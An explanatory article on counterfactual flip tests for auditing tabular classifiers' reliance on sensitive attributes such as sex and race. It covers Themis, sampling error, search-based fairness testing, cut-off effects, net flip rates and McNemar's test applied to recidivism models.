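# Counterfactual flip tests for measuring a classifier's reliance on sensitive or spurious attributes in tabular data

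## What a flip test asks of a classifier

A counterfactual flip test checks whether a classifier's decisions depend on one attribute, such as an applicant's sex, a defendant's race or the hospital that supplied a patient's record. The tester takes a record, changes only that attribute, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the decisions. The flip rate is the share of tested records whose decision changes. The test is called counterfactual because the altered record describes a case that did not occur. Auditors and researchers mostly apply it to decisions about people, in lending, hiring or criminal justice, but they also use it to find models that depend on a feature with no lasting connection to the outcome.

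### One row, run twice

In tabular data, each row describes one case, often a person, and each column holds one attribute. Training data have a further column, the label, which records the outcome to predict. A classifier is a program that takes the attributes of a row and returns a class, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". Most classifiers first compute a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates a probability, and then compare it with a cut-off. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the "trainer", the algorithm that fits a model to past data, from the "screener", the fitted model that scores new applicants. A flip test runs the screener twice, without any retraining in between.

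Suppose a classifier predicts from census-style data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with a cut-off of 0.50. The figures below are invented, but the columns are real.

| | Age | Sex | Relationship | Hours per week | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base row | 38 | Male | Husband | 45 | 0.56 | Above $50,000 |
| Counterfactual row | 38 | Female | Husband | 45 | 0.49 | Not above $50,000 |

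The original record is the base row, the altered record is the counterfactual row, and the change of a single column between them is an attribute flip. Only the sex column differs, so it must account for the 0.07 fall in the score. The model therefore relies on sex to some extent. A model relies on an input column if its output depends on that column when the other inputs stay fixed. The predicted class changed because the base row's score was close to the cut-off; an equal fall from 0.80 to 0.73 would not have changed the class. The counterfactual row also describes a female husband, a combination that hardly ever occurs in real data. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, raises the same problem with changing race while keeping the zip code.

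Flip tests are used on columns that hold sensitive or spurious attributes. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that for legal or ethical reasons should not drive the decision. Those reasons may still apply when the attribute improves the predictions. A spurious attribute predicts the outcome in the training data but may not predict it once the model is in use. For example, if one hospital in the training data takes the most serious referrals, a model can score patients as high-risk because of the hospital's code. Those scores will mislead once the hospital's intake changes or another hospital adopts the model.

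A proxy is a column correlated with the attribute under test. A model can use a proxy to treat groups differently without using the attribute itself. Zip code is the standard example for race. In the worked row, the relationship column has the value "husband", which almost certainly means the person is a man, so a model without a sex column could still treat married men differently from everyone else. Other values in that column, such as "own child" or "not in family", apply to both sexes and are much weaker evidence of sex.

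### Three questions that sound alike

"Would the decision have been different if the applicant had been a woman?" is a natural but ambiguous way to describe a flip test. It can refer to changing only the sex recorded in the table, or to the applicant having lived as a woman. People also ask it when they have noticed that women as a group do worse. Each of these three questions requires different evidence.

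Whether a model uses the sensitive attribute depends only on the model. The model gives a score f(x, a) to a row whose sensitive attribute has the value a and whose other columns hold the values x. An attribute flip compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′), where a′ is the other value of the attribute. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built a software-testing tool, Themis, around this comparison. They call software causally fair with respect to a characteristic if changing that characteristic never alters the output, for any input. Checking a row takes two runs of the program, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct output, because the two outputs should be the same. A single changed output proves that the model relies on the attribute, but an unchanged output for one row proves little, since the model may use the attribute on other rows.

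Whether this person would have been treated differently as a member of the other group depends on both the model and the world. If the man in the worked row had been a woman, the relationship column would not be "husband", and the occupation and weekly hours might differ too. We therefore need to compare f(x, a) with f(x′, a′), where x′ is what the other columns would have held. We can't observe x′, so we have to derive it from a theory of how sex affects the other columns, or approximate it by finding a comparable woman.

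Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, illustrate the difference with a synthetic hiring dataset. The classifier has two inputs, hair length and work experience, which both correlate with gender. It has no gender column to flip, so a tester knows before running anything that the model does not rely on gender. But its prediction for a woman may well differ from its prediction for the man she would have been, because his hair length and work experience might both have been different. Black and colleagues treat such a difference as a reason to investigate, since a gap in experience may justify a gap in hiring or may itself be the product of discrimination.

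Whether groups fare differently needs no altered rows at all. The group gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives the usual formula, under the name "demographic parity gap":

|P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 0)|

Here Ŷ = 1 is the favourable prediction and A is the group. If a lender's software approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40, the group gap is 10 percentage points.

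The presence or absence of a group gap does not establish whether a model uses the attribute, and Galhotra and colleagues give examples of both cases. If lending software uses only income and savings, older applicants receive more loans because they have more of both on average, so a gap between age groups appears although age is not an input. Other software might approve a random 30% of applicants of one race and the 30% of the other race who have the largest savings. The approval rates are then equal, although race determines which procedure an applicant goes through. A gap can also disappear when the software favours one race in some applications and the other race in an equal number of others.

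A plain flip test, which changes one attribute and leaves the other columns fixed, shows whether a classifier relies on that attribute. It can show whether a person would have received a different decision had their attribute been different only under further assumptions about the other columns. The gap in decisions between groups has to be measured separately.

### From fictitious CVs to software

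The idea of changing one characteristic and seeing whether the decision changes is older than machine learning. Researchers in Britain were sending employers fictitious job applications to study the treatment of minorities by 1970, and in the same decade the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began sending minority and white testers to the same sellers and landlords. In-person tests are hard to control. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a study by Ayres and Siegelman in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealers. The testers were all between 28 and 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did, but a critic could always point to some remaining difference between the testers.

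Applicants who exist only on paper are easier to equalise. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans drew a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for names common among African Americans, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Each employer usually received four different CVs, two stronger and two weaker, with an African-American name randomly assigned to one of each quality. The same CV went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so differences between CVs average out. The CVs were therefore not pairs identical except for the name, as *Testing discrimination in practice* describes them and many readers picture them. In a much larger experiment of the same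 type, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

The logic of these experiments applies unchanged to software. In ordinary records, race is correlated with schooling, address and income, so an observer cannot tell which of them affected the decision. An experimenter removes that correlation by setting race independently of the rest. *Testing discrimination in practice* interprets most such studies as tests of "blindness", meaning whether the decision-maker directly uses the sensitive attribute. This is the human counterpart of a classifier's reliance. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, find the same causal idea in algorithmic fairness criteria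 and in the US Supreme Court's "but-for" test, although what counts as discrimination in law is a broader question.

A classifier can also process two versions of the same row without either run affecting the other. The result then holds for that individual row, provided the classifier always returns the same output for the same input. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same CV under two names without revealing the experiment, so their evidence concerns averages. About 8.4% of the advertisements produced more callbacks for the white names and 3.5% produced more for the African-American names, but for any single employer the cause might have been the name or the other contents of the CVs. Kleinberg and colleagues make this difference a central argument about discrimination law. They argue that one can test how an algorithm's decision would have changed with a different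 feature, but cannot meaningfully ask a person the same question, because the person may lie or may not know. They add that such testing requires access, and they want the law to oblige organisations to store their models and training data for examination.

Names are also an indirect way to signal race. An employer may overlook a name, or read social class into it as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked the second possibility against data on mothers' education and found little support for it. An attribute flip changes the recorded value itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a name.

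In other respects the flip test is weaker than the CV experiments. Those experiments measured the choices of real employers, whereas a flip test covers only the model and leaves out the recruiter who overrules it or the advertisement that never reached some applicants. Many automated systems also have no sensitive column to flip. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, audits of algorithms test for blindness less often than audits of people do, partly because designers have usually removed the attribute already, and removing it generally does not make a model fair, since proxies remain.

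### Counterfactual explanations and other neighbours

A separate line of research studies counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For someone whom the income classifier scores at 0.47, a search might find that four more working hours a week would raise the score above 0.50. These methods start with the desired decision and search for a small change, in any permitted column, that produces it, whereas a flip test makes a chosen change and observes whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which looks for individual cases of discrimination, warns against confusing the two, and Dahal and Kacker (2026) make the same distinction in *TabChange*.

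The confusion can lead a reader to conclude wrongly that sex played no part. The search stops at a change that works, so even if it returns "four more hours", changing the sex column might have worked just as well.

The name "flip test" also has more than one meaning. Black and colleagues compare each woman with a male counterpart who resembles her, and the two may differ in several columns. *ComplAI* (2022), a framework for assessing models, uses "counterfactual flip-test" for a comparison between a record and its nearest neighbour in the other group. Both methods compare how similar people fare, so their results are not flip rates in the sense of the worked row.

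### The datasets and models that recur

Three public datasets dominate this research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit.

- Adult holds 48,842 records from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The worked row follows its columns, which on the page of the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the archive that hosts the data, include a two-valued "sex" and a "relationship" column with the values "Husband" and "Wife".
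- COMPAS contains defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-assessment tool of that name scored in 2013 and 2014, and the usual task is to predict whether they reoffend within two years. The label in fact records new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on conduct. A classifier that researchers train on these data is also a different model from the commercial tool.
- German Credit describes 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with a label for whether they repaid on time.

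In the popular release of German Credit, sex and marital status share one column. Fabris and colleagues explain that this column uses the same code for single men and for women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. Flipping "sex" in this dataset therefore changes a value whose meaning is unknown, and the resulting flip rate cannot be interpreted. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* still lists sex as the protected attribute for German Credit. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) found that researchers continue to rely on the three datasets despite their known faults, and assembled 44 tabular datasets to widen the choice.

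Most classifiers in this literature are conventional models trained separately on each table. A newer type, the tabular foundation model, is a pretrained network that predicts rows of a new table from labelled rows supplied as input, without training on that table. One example is TabPFN, which *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) examines. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have become leading methods for tabular prediction and are increasingly used in high-stakes decisions, while their fairness remains largely unexplored. In a flip test on one of these models, the tester also has to supply the same labelled rows in both runs, because those rows help determine every score. A different set of labelled rows could give a different flip rate from the same network.

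## How a single-attribute flip test is run

A tester who can put altered rows through a classifier can run a flip test without seeing inside the model. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the base rows.
2. Choose the new value for each row. With two values there is no real choice: "male" becomes "female" and "female" becomes "male".
3. Copy each base row and write the new value into the copy, which becomes the counterfactual row.
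4. Recompute any column that the software calculates from the changed one.
5. Run the classifier on both rows with the same cut-off.
6. Count the base rows whose predicted class changes, and divide by the number of base rows.

In symbols, the flip rate over n base rows is

flip rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ, aᵢ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ, aᵢ′)]

Here ŷ is the predicted class, aᵢ is the recorded value of the attribute in row i, aᵢ′ is the new value, and xᵢ is everything else in the row. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two predicted classes differ and 0 if they agree. If 50 of 1,000 base rows change class, the flip rate is 5%, whichever direction the changes are in.

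### Changing one column properly

Many models accept only numerical inputs, so the software often replaces the sex column with two columns, "sex = male" and "sex = female", and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other. This is called one-hot encoding. If a tester changes only one of the two numbers, the row describes a person who is both male and female, or neither, and the model will still return a score. The safe method is to change the value in the original table and then run the row through the same preparation code as the base row.

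Rerunning the preparation code after the flip also updates computed columns. A lender's software might calculate an indicator for "woman under 30" from sex and age. If that column keeps its old value, the model still receives the old sex through it, and the test can miss some of the model's reliance on sex. But the preparation code has to keep its settings from training. If it rescales every column using the averages of the altered table, the two runs differ by more than the flip.

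An attribute flip leaves columns that are only correlated with the attribute unchanged, which is why the worked row has a female husband. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also updates columns that depend logically on the protected attribute, so "husband" becomes "wife" when sex changes. One of the paper's examples shows how this choice can change the result. A program generates job applicants and adds 5 to the college rank of those above a certain value of "ethnicity". A second program decides whom to hire from college rank and years of experience. Akash and colleagues changed the ethnicity of 30,000 generated applicants, adjusted their college rank to match, and found that 2,250 hiring decisions (7.5%) changed. An attribute flip would have changed none, because the hiring program does not take ethnicity as an input. The 7.5% measures an effect of ethnicity through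 college rank. Measuring it requires knowing how ethnicity affects rank, which is easy here only because a program generated the applicants.

The tool that Dahal and colleagues present in *TabChange* changes the attribute alone if it is only weakly related to the other columns. Otherwise, a plain flip might produce an unrealistic row, so the tool uses a neural network to adjust the related columns too.

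Some classifiers return slightly different scores each time they process the same row. A tester can measure this noise by running each base row twice and counting how often the class differs. If 2% of rows change class between these identical runs, a 2% flip rate is little evidence that the classifier relies on the attribute.

### Themis and the causal discrimination score

Galhotra and colleagues designed Themis to run these steps automatically and compute a score from the results, and they knew of no earlier testing method that did so. Their causal discrimination score is the fraction of all possible inputs for which some change to the chosen attributes, with everything else fixed, changes the output. For one attribute with two values, this is the flip rate when every possible input is used as a base row. For an attribute with more values, or several attributes at once, an input counts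 if any of the alternatives changes the output.

A realistic program has too many possible inputs to run them all, so Themis tests a sample. The user supplies a schema listing the columns and their permitted values. Version 2.0 of the tool, described in *Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), then fills the non-sensitive columns with values drawn uniformly at random and runs the program on every combination of the sensitive values. Each random draw gives a set of inputs that differ only in their sensitive values, and the score is the share of sets in which at least two outputs differ.

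The Themis paper demonstrates this on a toy loan program with invented races. The program approves green and orange applicants if they earn more than $50,000. It approves everyone else unless they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. Race therefore changes the decision in the two lower income brackets, in opposite directions, but makes no difference above $100,000, where everyone gets a loan. If Themis draws the three income brackets equally often, the exact score for race is two-thirds, close to the tool's estimate of 66.9%.

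How long Themis keeps sampling depends on a margin of error:

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

In this formula, p is the share of sampled inputs that have counted so far, r is the number of inputs sampled, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). After sampling a minimum number of inputs, Themis computes the margin after each new one and stops when the margin falls below a limit the user sets. It also stores every output, so it never runs the same input twice.

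Adding characteristics to the test never lowers the score. If changing race alone alters the output for an input, that input still counts when the tester can change race, sex or both, and other inputs may count too. Themis uses this property to run fewer tests when it searches for every set of characteristics whose score exceeds a threshold. If race alone exceeds it, the tool can skip every larger set that includes race. In Galhotra and colleagues' evaluation, this reduced the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average, although a few very large reductions account for much of that average and the geometric mean is about 26. Testing more characteristics together also gives more chances to change each output, so a score of 50% for four characteristics together is weaker evidence about any one of them than a score of 50% for that characteristic alone.

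Galhotra and colleagues applied the tool to 20 classifiers from eight software systems. Four of the systems, which supplied 12 of the classifiers, used published methods for avoiding discrimination, and the other four used standard machine learning. The training data came from Adult and German Credit, but nobody can recover an applicant's sex from German Credit, so only the Adult results have a clear meaning. In those results, a decision tree designed to avoid gender discrimination had a group gap of just 0.52% between the sexes but a causal discrimination score of 11.27%. Changing gender helped in about as many cases as it hurt. The same tree scored 38.40% for race, and 77.2% for gender, marital status and race together. One standard model reached 98.1% for race and country combined, a pair with very many alternative values for each input. The standard models generally scored lower than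 those designed to avoid discrimination, except for logistic regression.

The scores are a poor estimate of how many people a model would affect. The 11% that Galhotra and colleagues report is a share of random combinations of column values, which they call "individuals".

The published scores also contain visible sampling error. Galhotra and colleagues prove that, across all possible inputs, the group gap cannot exceed the causal discrimination score. If one group has a higher approval rate on otherwise identical inputs, changing the group must change the classifier's output for some of those inputs. Yet the gap exceeds the score in seven of the published pairs, once by 1.7 percentage points (8.90% against 7.20%).

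### Sampling error and zero flips

Rearranging the formula for the margin gives the number of base rows that a tester needs. To pin down a flip rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, the sum is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 rows

Halving the margin takes four times as many rows, about 7,300. More rows are also needed for rates nearer to 50%. With a margin of one point, a rate of 20% takes about 6,150 rows and a rate of 50% takes 9,604. These are counts of base rows, since running the model on two versions of a row yields only one observation. German Credit has only 1,000 rows, so even a tester who used all of them could estimate a 5% flip rate for similar applicants only to within about 1.4 points.

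This margin covers only sampling error. If a tester flips the attribute in every row of a fixed table, the flip rate for that table is exact, and the margin matters only for conclusions about further cases from the same source. The margin does not account for differences between the rows and the model's users, such as when they come from different countries.

The formula fails when no row flips. With p = 0 the margin is zero however few rows have been run, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum sample, even though the program may still discriminate. A better approach is to calculate how high the true flip rate could be when no flips are observed. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent rows all keep their class is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which serves as an approximate upper limit. Zero flips in 1,000 rows are therefore compatible with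 a true rate of about 0.3%, which for a lender with a million applications would mean 3,000 decisions that depend on the attribute. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 rows without a flip.

Sampling can never bring the limit down to zero, but a mathematical proof sometimes can for small neural networks. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe two copies of a network as a set of equations and inequalities, require both copies to have the same non-protected inputs, and use a solver to search for the largest possible difference between their outputs. They certify a network as fair if this maximum is at most 0.05, as it was for two of their 20 networks. Another solver, Fairify, reported discriminatory rows in both, so either one solver's results are wrong or the two solvers apply the definition differently. Such a certificate deserves an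 independent check before anyone relies on it.

### Attributes with more than two values

The race column in Adult has five values, so each base row has four possible counterfactual rows. The tester can pick one of the four at random, test one chosen pair of values (such as Black and white) at a time, or count a row if any of the four changes the class, as Themis does. These rules can give very different results. Suppose that 20% of the rows change class under exactly one of the four alternatives and the rest never do. Counting any change gives a flip rate of 20%, while picking an alternative at random gives 5%. Both figures correctly describe the same model, so a flip rate for such an attribute is ambiguous unless the tester states the rule. Separate rates for each pair of values are the most informative because they also show which groups the model distinguishes between.

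For a continuous attribute such as age, the tester must also choose how far to shift the value. Galhotra and colleagues' definitions apply only to categories, and they suggest binning other columns, for example into under 40 and over 40. But a classifier that takes age in years must still be given a number, and changing 39 to 41 is a much smaller change than 20 to 70, although both cross the same boundary. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives an example of a discriminatory row in which age changes from 23 to 33. If the prediction changes, the model relies on age, but a flip rate measured with ten-year shifts would probably be lower with two-year shifts. A tester can avoid choosing one size arbitrarily by repeating the test with shifts of, say, 1, 5, 10 and 20 years and reporting a flip rate for each. Large shifts more often produce unrealistic rows, such as a 20-year-old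 with 25 years of employment.

Even a full set of flip rates doesn't measure how far a single person's score can move. Akash and colleagues (2025) measure this by counting "discrimination clusters". They take one row, run the network on every combination of protected values, divide the range of scores from 0 to 1 into bands 0.05 wide, and count the bands that contain at least one score. A row has one cluster if the network ignores its protected attributes, and 20 at most. A row can have several clusters without flipping if they all lie on the same side of the cut-off. But with a cut-off of 0.50, only ten bands fit on each side, so any row with more than ten clusters must flip between some pair of combinations.

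Twelve of their networks predict income from Adult, and eight predict from a bank's marketing data whether a client will subscribe to a service. For each network, the solver searched for rows whose output changes with the protected attributes, and Akash and colleagues counted the clusters for each row it found. Averaged over repeated runs, the highest count was between 8.5 and 18.8 for the income networks and at most 9 for the bank networks. To find the highest possible count, they added a randomised search that starts from the rows the solver found. In one income network with 90 combinations of protected values, this search found rows with 19 clusters. For the people these rows describe, changing only the protected attributes could move the score across almost its entire range. On average, only 3.8 of the 2,245 discriminatory rows from that search had 19 clusters. The maximum therefore describes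 a model's worst case, and a rate is still needed to show how often the model behaves this way.

### Where the base rows come from

A flip rate is measured over a set of base rows, and the same model can have very different rates on different sets. In the toy loan program, race changes the decision for two-thirds of uniformly drawn inputs. But if nine in ten of a bank's real applicants earn more than $100,000, race can change the decision for at most one applicant in ten.

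Uniform random inputs, the default in Themis, give every combination of values the same weight. This helps find faults because the sample can include combinations that are missing from the available data but might still turn up in use. However, hardly any of the inputs resemble real people, and many are impossible. By Du and Chen's count, the columns of Adult allow about 4.8 billion different rows. The dataset has 45,222 usable records, fewer than one for every 100,000 possible rows, so almost all the cases in a uniform sample are ones nobody has observed.

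Real records give a flip rate for an actual population if they are a fair sample of the people the model will be applied to. Records from outside the training data are preferable, since a model that fits its training rows very closely may give them scores far from the cut-off, where flips are less likely. Galhotra and colleagues call what this kind of test measures "apparent" discrimination. The user gives Themis a set of inputs, or a description of how often each kind of input occurs, and Themis computes the score on those. It reports no confidence level, because the result is only as reliable as the user's belief that the inputs are representative. Galhotra and colleagues also warn that restricting the test to one population can hide reliance that would appear elsewhere. For example, a bank that has so far lent only to salaried customers cannot use its own records to find out how the model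 treats the self-employed.

For most purposes, real records are better because people usually want to know how many actual decisions depend on the attribute. Uniform inputs are a useful supplement when few records exist or when the model will soon be used on a new group of people.

### Searching for rows that flip

A third approach is to search for rows whose predicted class flips when the sensitive attribute changes. A typical search starts with a real record and a copy that differs only in that attribute. If the model gives both the same class, the algorithm makes the same change to other columns in both rows and tests them again. White-box algorithms use the model's internals, such as its gradients, to choose changes that are likely to separate the two predictions, while black-box algorithms use only the model's outputs and proceed by trial and error. Both kinds of search tend to move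 towards rows with scores close to the cut-off, where even slight reliance on the attribute is enough to change the class.

Search is a good way to find out whether a model relies on the attribute at all, because one flipping row shows that it does, and a search may find one where 1,000 random rows produced none. The share of generated rows that flip is not a flip rate in any population, because the algorithm selects rows that are likely to flip. That share depends on how well the algorithm searches as well as on how the model behaves. An early example, *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018), reported its success as a share of the inputs it generated, which is a sensible measure for comparing search algorithms.

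In Du and Chen's experiments, the proportion of discriminatory rows found depended on the search algorithm. They tested six algorithms on eight datasets, each with two or three sensitive attributes, using logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of neural network. Every run produced 10,000 distinct rows, and the main measure was the proportion that were discriminatory. For one of the neural networks, trained on Adult and tested for gender, this was 22.6% with the least successful algorithm and 32.5% with the most successful. The type of model, training procedure, data and attribute were the same in both cases.

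Du and Chen contribute CausalFT, which can be added to any of the six algorithms. It estimates from the training data which other column the sensitive attribute affects most strongly; for age in Adult, this is marital status. It then lets the two rows of a pair differ in that column as well as in the sensitive attribute, and keeps both columns fixed while the algorithm alters the rest. Finally, it tries to match each resulting row with a real record that differs only in the sensitive attribute, so that the pairs it reports are proper attribute flips. On a Dutch dataset, with gender as the attribute, adding CausalFT raised the number of discriminatory rows among 10,000 from 3,020 to 3,440. The number rose because the search got better at finding rows where the neural network's dependence on gender mattered, not because that dependence increased.

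CausalFT did better than the unaided algorithm in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%. This is good evidence that it improves the search, but only a third of the comparisons concern discriminatory rows. The others use two measures of the gap between groups. Du and Chen compute these on the generated rows too, so the measures do not describe real groups.

The proportions can still roughly rank models if the algorithm and the number of rows are held constant. For instance, the simplest black-box algorithm in the study found 22.6% discriminatory rows in the neural network, 15.0% in logistic regression and 13.9% in random forests, again for gender in Adult. The ranking may not hold among real applicants, because each model has its own regions where rows flip easily, and real applicants may fall in one model's regions more often than in another's.

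*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) uses both kinds of test. It estimates the share of discriminatory rows by repeated sampling over 100 rounds. Separately, it searches for a single discriminatory row by combining ordinary runs of the network with a solver that computes which inputs would change the outcome.

The rows found by a search can also be used to repair the model. Du and Chen gave the two rows of each discriminatory pair the same label, added them to the training data and retrained the models. For one type of neural network, the proportion of discriminatory rows found by a new search fell by up to 29 percentage points, while accuracy fell by at most 5.8 points. Because the new proportion also comes from a search, the drop shows that rows whose prediction flips had become harder to find. To learn how many real decisions the retraining had changed,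 they would have needed to flip the attribute in a sample of real records before and after retraining.

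## What the size and direction of a flip rate mean

Two models with the same flip rate can differ in how heavily they rely on the attribute and in which group they favour. For example, all of one model's flips may favour men, while half of the other's favour men and half favour women. To tell these models apart, a tester needs the scores behind the decisions and a separate count of the flips in each direction.

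### How the cut-off affects the rate

Suppose a tester has 1,000 male base rows, and changing sex from male to female lowers every man's score by exactly 0.05. A man's prediction flips only if his score is at the cut-off or less than 0.05 above it. If 120 of the men score between 0.50 and 0.55, a cut-off of 0.50 gives a flip rate of 12%. If only 10 score between 0.80 and 0.85, a cut-off of 0.80 gives a flip rate of 1%. The model and its reliance on sex are the same in both cases, but fewer men score just above the higher cut-off.

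Ranking models by their flip rates is risky. A model that gives most people scores near 0 or 1 has few rows close to a cut-off of 0.50, so its flip rate can be low even if it relies on sex more than another model does. A lender's flip rate can also fall when it raises its cut-off in a recession, even if the model hasn't changed.

A flip rate can also be low overall but high among the people who receive the favourable decision. If a model approves 5% of applicants, and 1% of all applicants would lose their approval after the flip, one approval in five depends on the attribute.

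### Recording score differences

To fix the cut-off problem, an auditor can record each row's score change, f(x, a′) − f(x, a), as well as whether its class changes. In the example, the average score change is −0.05 whichever cut-off the lender uses.

The average change in score can be signed or absolute. If half of the scores rise by 0.05 and half fall by 0.05, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.05. The spread also matters because an average change of 0.01 could come from a shift of about 0.01 for everyone or a shift of 0.20 for one person in twenty and none for the rest.

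In real models, flipping an attribute seldom changes every score by the same amount. In logistic regression, the flip adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which the model converts into a probability p. Subtracting 0.2 from the log-odds lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.45, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.94. For such a model, a tester can therefore use differences in log-odds to compare reliance across the whole range of scores.

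Some recent audits report both kinds of measure. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make decisions about people, reports the flip rate and the difference between the highest and lowest scores across six groups. Random variation alone makes the range of six scores wider than the gap between two, so the benchmark compares the observed range with the range that noise would produce across six runs.

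Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, apply the pairing to software that ranks CVs by their similarity to a job description. They used language models to help write 100 base CVs, then made nine versions of each that vary signals of sex, age, residence, language and disability. A flip occurs when a candidate enters or leaves the top ten. They analyse the score changes with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the changes tend to go in one direction and gives larger changes more weight.

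Yashwant and colleagues rank each altered CV only against other CVs with the same alteration. If an alteration lowered every score by 0.05, the order would stay the same and the flip rate would be zero. But an employer who received one such CV among unaltered ones would rank it lower. The score is worth keeping because only the score difference would show this penalty.

### Flips that cancel

The net flip rate is the number of flips in one direction minus the number in the other, divided by the number of base rows. Suppose a tester changes the recorded sex from male to female in 1,000 rows, and 60 lose a favourable prediction while 10 gain one. The flip rate is 7% and the net flip rate is 5% against women. If 35 lose and 35 gain, the flip rate is still 7% but the net flip rate is zero. The share of favourable predictions stays the same, although 70 predictions depend on sex.

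Counting the direction of flips takes more care when the base rows include both groups. If a model favours men, men lose favourable predictions when the tester records them as women, and women gain them when the tester records them as men. Subtracting the gains from the losses would cancel out a consistent preference. The tester should instead count the flips in which each value of the attribute received the better prediction.

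### Joshi's four recidivism models

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) flipped race in data from the US National Institute of Justice. The models predict whether a person will reoffend, so "will not reoffend" is the favourable prediction. The paper's tables cover 10,949 white and 14,801 Black people, or 25,750 in all, although its text mentions 250,000 observations. The rates below are calculated from the tables.

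| Model | Predictions that flip | Flip rate | Better when recorded as Black | Better when recorded as white | Net flip rate and the race it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69 | 0.3% | 27 | 42 | 0.1%, white |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 619 | 2.4% | 619 | 0 | 2.4%, Black |
| Random forest | 681 | 2.6% | 320 | 361 | 0.2%, white |
| Gradient boosting | 717 | 2.8% | 585 | 132 | 1.8%, Black |

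Three of the models have similar flip rates but treat race very differently. Linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted columns much as logistic regression does, flipped about 2.4% of each group, and every flip favoured the value "Black". When Joshi recorded white people as Black, 265 predictions changed from "will reoffend" to "will not reoffend". When he recorded Black people as white, 354 changed to "will reoffend". Subtracting the 265 improvements from the 354 losses would give a net rate of 0.3% and hide this preference almost completely.

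The predictions of the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, flipped for about 2.6% of each group. Among white people, 136 predictions improved and 153 worsened. Among Black people, 208 improved and 184 worsened. A forest can use race differently for different people, for instance by raising the predicted risk of young Black men and lowering that of older ones. Accidental patterns that the trees picked up from the training data would also tend to produce balanced flips. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way 681 predictions depend on the recorded race.

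Linear discriminant analysis and gradient boosting gave white people the favourable prediction more often, by 4.9 and 4.7 percentage points respectively, yet changing only the race column tended to favour the value "Black". Both results can hold because other columns correlated with race also affect the predictions. Joshi describes the two models as possibly practising "reverse discrimination". The flips support only the narrower conclusion that the race column, taken by itself, pushes these models' predictions in Black people's favour.

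### What McNemar's test detects

Joshi tested the flips with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) explain its logic in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The null hypothesis is that the favourable outcome is equally common under both conditions. If so, each pair with differing outcomes is equally likely to go either way. The test ignores pairs with matching outcomes because they carry no information about direction.

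For b flips in one direction and c in the other, the simplest version calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Values of z beyond about 1.96 in either direction are significant at the 5% level. For white people in the random forest, z is (153 − 136) / √289, which is 1. An imbalance at least that large would arise about 32% of the time if both directions were equally likely. For white people in linear discriminant analysis, z is 265 / √265, or about 16, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

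McNemar's test checks whether the net flip rate differs from zero, not whether the model relies on the attribute. The random forest passes for both racial groups even though it has more flips (681) than linear discriminant analysis (619), which fails.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this blind spot in a simulation based on an AI agent that makes clinical decisions. In one scenario, changing the patient's description raised the probability of an action by 0.10 in every case. In another, it raised the probability by 0.10 in half of the cases and lowered it by 0.10 in the rest. With 300 cases, the average flip rates were nearly the same, at 12.2% and 11.7%. McNemar's test detected the uniform shift in 94.4% of the simulated audits and the opposing shifts in only 5.2%. With 50 cases, the test detected even the uniform shift in only 14.6% of audits.

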